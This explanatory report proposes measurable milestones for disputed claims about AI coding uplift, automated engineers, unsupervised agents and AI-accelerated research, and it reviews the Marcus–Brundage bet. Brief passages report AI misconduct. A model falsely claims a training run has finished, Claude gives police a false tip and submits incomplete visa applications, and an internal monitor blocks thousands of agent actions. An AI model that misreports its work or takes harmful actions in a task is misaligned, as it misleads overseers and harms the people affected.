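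Some designers of the old tests never thought that one test would be enough. An organiser of a 2015 effort to replace the Turing test, which included the Winograd challenge, wrote in Scientific American that "there cannot be one ultimate test of intelligence". There was also no single original definition of intelligence to abandon, since a survey from about twenty years ago, cited by Aguilera Briones, had already collected more than seventy.

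Both complaints are partly right, and we can judge which one applies case by case. A sceptic has good reason to reject a passed test if they can name an ability the test was supposed to require and show that the system lacks it. They should also say in advance what would change their mind. Marcus's bet does this, even if his requirements are too strict. Chollet's team announced its harder version of ARC-AGI and applied it only to later results, though scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

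Enthusiasts can lower the standard too. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, yet even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's trial. One small trial doesn't cover the whole economy, but its result makes an "AGI era" hard to reconcile with the company's definition.

### Uneven abilities

Some researchers think there is no single threshold for AI to cross, according to an April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues. These researchers argue that a system may write code like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning, and that nobody agrees on how to combine such results into one measure. If the ten mental abilities counted equally, a system with full marks on nine and none on long-term memory would score 90%, even though it couldn't remember what a colleague had told it last week.

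The missing abilities may matter a great deal or hardly at all, and an overall score doesn't show which. Suppose an AI beats people at eight of ten abilities, a score of 80%, and each job needs three of the ten. If every combination of three is equally common, the AI has all the abilities needed for 47% of jobs (56 of the 120 combinations). If every job needs at least one of the two missing abilities, the AI can't do any job on its own.

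Sarma and colleagues reply that some definitions remain coherent even when a system's abilities are uneven. "Performs all tasks at expert level" still has a clear meaning, and an uneven system hasn't reached that level yet, though it is hard to judge how close it is. They recommend tracking several abilities separately, much as the AI Futures Project's definition of an Automated Coder does for one kind of work.

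With separate thresholds, people still have to choose which abilities to track and how high to set each threshold, but they can disagree about one without reopening the others. They can also act on a threshold before they agree about AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have safety rules that take effect when a model gains particular dangerous abilities. An AI that could help someone make a biological weapon would require a response even if it couldn't learn a card game or build a model Ferrari.

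## Milestones that would settle the claims still in dispute

Four claims about AI, all narrower than the claim that it has general intelligence, are still in dispute in December 2026. Employers and governments would act differently if they knew which were true. People could settle them without agreeing on what intelligence is, as long as they agree beforehand on what to observe and what threshold to use. The table gives a possible test for each.

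| Claim | Observation | Threshold | Who measures it | How long it must hold | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes ordinary software teams much faster | Finished work per engineer, with and without AI | 50% more, with the whole 95% interval above 20% (new) | Researchers independent of the firms and the AI companies | 12 months | The whole interval is below 20% after two years of use |
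| AI can replace software engineers | Coding output without engineers and without AI | A smaller loss without engineers than without AI (AI Futures Project), and a loss under 25% (adapted from Planned Obsolescence) | Outside evaluators at a leading AI company | 6 months | Projects do worse without engineers than without AI |
| Agents can hold a job unsupervised | Whether employers keep agents on | As often as people in the same jobs, with no extra checking (new) | Employers and an outside auditor | 6 months in each of 200 jobs | Employers keep clearly fewer agents, or agents do serious unauthorised things |
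| AI is speeding up AI research | The pace of progress at a leading company | Twice the earlier pace because of AI (Anthropic) | At least two outside groups with full access | 12 months | The old pace returns while AI use grows, or something else explains the rise |

The word "new" marks thresholds that have no published source, and none of the time periods has one either. A reader who finds 50% too strict can pick another figure, but should do so before seeing any results. The last column is included because a test that can only confirm a claim is of little use. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, likewise lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

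### Ordinary software teams

Studies of coding agents have found gains in finished work of between zero and about 30%, even where the amount of code rose far more. A 50% gain would be clearly larger, and a team could hardly get it just by writing code faster. If coding takes 40 of a project's 100 hours, AI would have to make coding six times faster, without slowing anything else, to cut the total to 67 hours and raise output by half.

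The condition on the interval guards against estimates that are high by chance. A study that found a 50% gain with an interval from 5% to 110% would not settle the claim. A precise estimate of 30% would show that AI makes these teams faster, but not much faster. The study of 718 firms, which ruled out a gain above 12%, would already count against the claim if those firms had used agents for two years instead of about one.

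A large firm could run the test by drawing lots to decide which teams get agents now and which wait a year. Managers would assign the work, so developers couldn't hold back the tasks where AI helps most, as they did in METR's second trial. Someone should estimate each feature's size before anyone knows which team will build it, so that teams can't raise their score by splitting work into smaller pieces. Only features that customers still use three months after release should count.

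The main obstacle is that few firms still have teams without agents, and staff told to stop using agents might use them through private accounts or leave. A firm could more easily assign access to the newest model at random, but that, like METR's comparison of two Claude models, wouldn't show the total gain from agents.

### Replacing engineers: a test by choice

The best-known milestone for the second claim is the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. This milestone arrives when the leading AI company would get more done with AI and no software engineers than with engineers who write all the code by hand.

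An AI could make engineers 20 times as productive and still not reach this milestone. For instance, if it wrote perfect code but couldn't work out what the company needed, it would be useless without the engineers, and a company that had to choose between the two would keep the engineers and give up the AI.

Reaching the milestone wouldn't make engineers redundant, either. Suppose a company gets 100 units of coding done with engineers alone, 110 with AI alone and 2,000 with both. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but firing them would still cut its output by about 95%. Most people wouldn't call that replacement, so the table includes a second condition.

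That condition comes from Ajeya Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026, she defined near-full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2026. In August, the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) used a milestone called "parity", which extends the Automated Coder's choice to all technical staff. Cotra expects the two milestones to be reached at about the same time. In the example above they would be far apart, so her expectation depends on people's contribution shrinking quickly once AI can work alone.

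### When the Automated Coder might arrive

The AI Futures Project used to forecast the milestone mainly from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace an engineer. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had lowered his estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one. The forecast also depends heavily on whether horizons will grow faster and faster. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that one assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

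In August the AI Futures Project therefore added a simpler method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain is the uplift minus one. The method assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals. If u is today's uplift and d is the doubling time in months, an uplift of 20 is

d × log₂((20 − 1)/(u − 1))

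months away. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19. Four doublings take the uplift from 2 to 3, 5, 9 and then 17, and another quarter of a doubling takes it to about 20. At five months each, 4.25 doublings take about 21 months, which points to May 2028.

If the uplift is only 1.2 today, the gain has to grow 95-fold, from 0.2 to 19. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, and moves the date to May 2029. Of Kokotajlo's three inputs, the table changes only today's uplift.

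| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's second trial | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | Upper estimate from the same trial | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.75 | Redwood Research's guess for research engineering at Anthropic | 4.7 | July 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff's own estimate | 2.7 | September 2027 |

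Halving today's gain delays the milestone by one doubling time. Plausible figures for today's uplift, from 1.2 to 4, therefore shift the date by about 20 months, and a good measurement would remove much of that uncertainty. The endpoint of 20 matters less, because raising it to 32, as in the project's full model, would add only three and a half months. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it affects every doubling. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, the same starting uplift of 2 would reach the milestone in November 2027.

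The project's two other methods, which use time horizons and revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and one of them had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his. The forecasts also assume that only technical difficulty slows progress, so if a government deliberately slowed it, a missed date would not show that the model was wrong.

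### What Anthropic's staff reported

The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees. In September 2025, 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users gave a median estimate of a 1.25x uplift. In April 2026, the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview put the figure at about 4x. The gain (the uplift minus 1) therefore rose from 0.25 to about 3 in seven months, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months.

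Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, so the AI Futures Project spread its improvement over a longer period and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised that estimate to 5 months, partly out of respect for two colleagues who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

The two surveys aren't directly comparable. The first figure is a median from a small group chosen for heavy use, and the second is a geometric mean from technical staff whose answers varied widely. Heavy users probably gained more than their colleagues, so a typical employee may have started below 1.25. But in another early survey, Anthropic's employees reported a 50% productivity gain. If the starting point was 1.5, the gain would have doubled only 2.6 times by the time the multiplier reached 4.

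Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also criticises Anthropic for not publishing the question or explaining what "productivity uplift" meant. The phrase could mean any of these:

- Staff would get as much done without AI if they all worked four times as fast.
- The company would get as much done without AI if it had four times as many people.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
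- AI did three quarters of the work.

The first is a much stronger claim than the others. Four times as many people can't finish a chain of experiments four times sooner if each experiment depends on the one before. Last week's work may also have included things nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Redwood's guess for the first meaning was about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering. If Redwood believed the true figure was 4, it would move its median date for an Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

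Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their gains, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. The AI Futures Project replies that a steady bias wouldn't affect the doubling time. That is true if staff always exaggerate by the same factor. For example, if the true gain was half the reported one on both dates, it still grew twelvefold. But if they overstated both gains by a fixed amount, say 0.2, the true gains were 0.05 and 2.8, which is a 56-fold rise and so a shorter doubling time.

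The bias may also have grown as the tools became more impressive and more fun to use. If 1.25 was right in September but the true figure in April was Redwood's 1.75, the gain only tripled, from 0.25 to 0.75, with a doubling time of 4.4 months. That is close to Kokotajlo's 5 months, so his forecast doesn't depend on the staff's figure of 4 being right.

### Stand-ins for a choice nobody will make

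The Automated Coder milestone depends on whether a company would sooner give up its engineers or its AI. No company will ever have to make that choice, because it can keep both, so the milestone could be reached without anyone noticing. It would be easy to ask executives which they would give up, but their answers wouldn't commit them to anything, and companies have reasons to exaggerate their models' abilities to investors and to play them down to regulators.

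Hypothetical questions can also confuse the people answering. Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview, and one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

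A small experiment would be better evidence. A company could randomly assign 40 similar projects to two groups for six months, with 20 losing their coding AI and 20 losing their engineers. In the second group, someone who can't program would tell the AI what the software should do. Six months is long enough for neglected maintenance to cause trouble. The experiment would still favor the AI somewhat, because its projects could use tools that engineers elsewhere in the company had built. Engineers who are out of practice at coding without AI would also make the first group look worse.

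Companies already run rough versions of this test by accident. An outage removes the AI for a few hours, and a public holiday removes most of the engineers while agents keep running. If finished work regularly fell more during outages than during holidays of the same length, that would suggest the milestone was near. It wouldn't prove it, because engineers can leave agents a queue of instructions before a holiday and catch up on delayed work after an outage.

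Spending is easier to observe but harder to interpret. A company that stops hiring engineers and buys more computing power probably expects to gain less from hiring another engineer than from spending the same money on AI. But it may still value all its existing engineers far more than the AI.

Job titles are worse evidence. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026) that the title "software engineer" would start to disappear by the end of 2026 and that "builder" would replace it. A firm could rename all its engineers and still employ just as many.

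Layoffs are at least real job losses, but counting them has two problems. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* (2026) called it plausible that more than 20% of software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area would lose their jobs in 2026. This claim has a number, a place and a date, but it would count an engineer who found a similar job the following week. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares its name with the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, describes the other problem. Chegg, which helps students with homework, and Stack Overflow, which answers programmers' questions, laid off staff because customers turned to AI instead, so those people lost their jobs without AI having to do their work.

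### Agents in real jobs

Holding a job is harder than completing a task, because a job lasts for months, priorities change and nobody lists all the work in advance. "Unsupervised" should mean that an agent needs no more checking than a new employee in the same job, since companies check people's work too.

Tests of this kind have begun. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes simulated vending-machine businesses, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Cotra's forecasts include two smaller jobs. In August, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and that a wedding for 100 was clearly out of reach. Cotra reasons, sensibly, that couples would pay for this, so the first wedding planned entirely by AI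 would have made news.

One failure in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview shows why checking matters. The model said a training run had finished because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. It found its mistake after the user questioned this. In an unsupervised job, the next person might have used a half-trained model. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a test of single tasks wouldn't show how often the mistakes go unnoticed.

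The test in the table would place agents in 200 varied office jobs at real employers, who would also hire people for the same posts. After six months, the employers would decide whom to keep. If they kept about 80% of each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about eight percentage points, so a smaller gap wouldn't show that either group was better. The test should count serious unauthorised actions separately, because an agent could do its daily work well and still empty a bank account. If none occurred in the agents' combined 1,200 months of work, we could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year.

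Current agents would probably fail that last condition. In October, the AI Forecast Ledger listed a news report that Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. Anthropic also supervises its own agents. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions there in August and blocked about 0.002% of them, or more than 20,000 actions. Some of these were surely harmless, but an employer would want to know how many were not.

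### The pace of AI research

Few people who have seen the evidence doubt that AI speeds up AI research a little. People disagree about whether it has doubled the pace, and METR's autumn assessment was too uncertain to settle the question.

Measuring researchers' uplift won't settle whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, because experts disagree about how much uplift that requires. In April, Anthropic estimated that it would need roughly ten times the uplift its staff reported, or about 40x. Redwood Research put the figure at about 5x, and thought the AI Futures Project's model implied about 8x. Someone who measured an uplift of 10x could therefore conclude that the pace had more than doubled or that it was nowhere near doubling, depending on which estimate they used.

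Uplift itself is also uncertain, even when it isn't estimated from surveys. Kwa (2026) tried to infer it from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5, because AI probably helps less with the most important code. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines for the same job, the estimate falls to about 2.

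A better test would measure progress directly and then look for the cause. A company could give its newest model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams, and to the rest two months later. Outside experts would judge both groups' findings without knowing which teams had the model. They should judge the findings again later, because early impressions have misled Anthropic before. In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, staff credited it with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or different in kind.

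Evaluators need access to do any of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If the evaluators can also publish enough of the evidence for others to check, this would fix the main weakness of METR's assessment.

The same post introduces an index of how much of the research Claude does. IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew up about 15,000 research tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated each on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. The index helps track who does the work, although it would be more convincing if people rated a sample.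 It doesn't measure speed, since AI could lead all of a company's research without the company making discoveries any sooner.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The most detailed test that a sceptic has agreed to is a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses, $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

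The two men chose the judges together and gave them broad discretion. A task counts if AI could do it at reasonable cost, even if nobody has tried. They suggest a limit of about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. The judges have not officially ruled on any task yet, so the verdicts below are estimates.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists | Unclear |
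| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Probably done |
| Write engaging obituaries without invented facts | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Not done, though AI has finished some games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Unclear, because reliability is unproven |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Partly shown |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | Not done |
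| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | Not done |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery | Arguable, from mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into formal ones | Probably done |

At the end of 2025, *2025 in AI predictions* credited AI with at most the reading task. In June 2026, Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence. But the bet requires AI to learn almost any new game, and in July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI still struggled to learn a complex board game from experience.

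For the coding task, Clark describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a whole program in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI estimated that this would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. The model couldn't see the original code, but it could run the original program and compare results, which is easier than working from a customer's description. The task also calls for "bug-free" code. The creator of the prediction market *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* called that standard untestable and asked for reasonably bug-free code instead.

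The formal-proof task became clearer after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. AI now has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into formal proofs, all correctly. The formal proofs of 2026 make success very likely, but most of them were of AI's own results, and a single failure would lose the point.

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. Three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize with little or no human help, so AI must do at least one of those even if it does the other seven. Mathematics gives him his best chance, if the judges count it as science. But they could reasonably reject both the Riemann proof, because a well-prepared mathematician guided it, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, because its computing cost millions of dollars, which is over the suggested limit.

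In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. They made that forecast before any of the mathematical results. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at dinner the night before whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. Books and screenplays may not improve as suddenly, because a model can't use a program to check whether a chapter is good.
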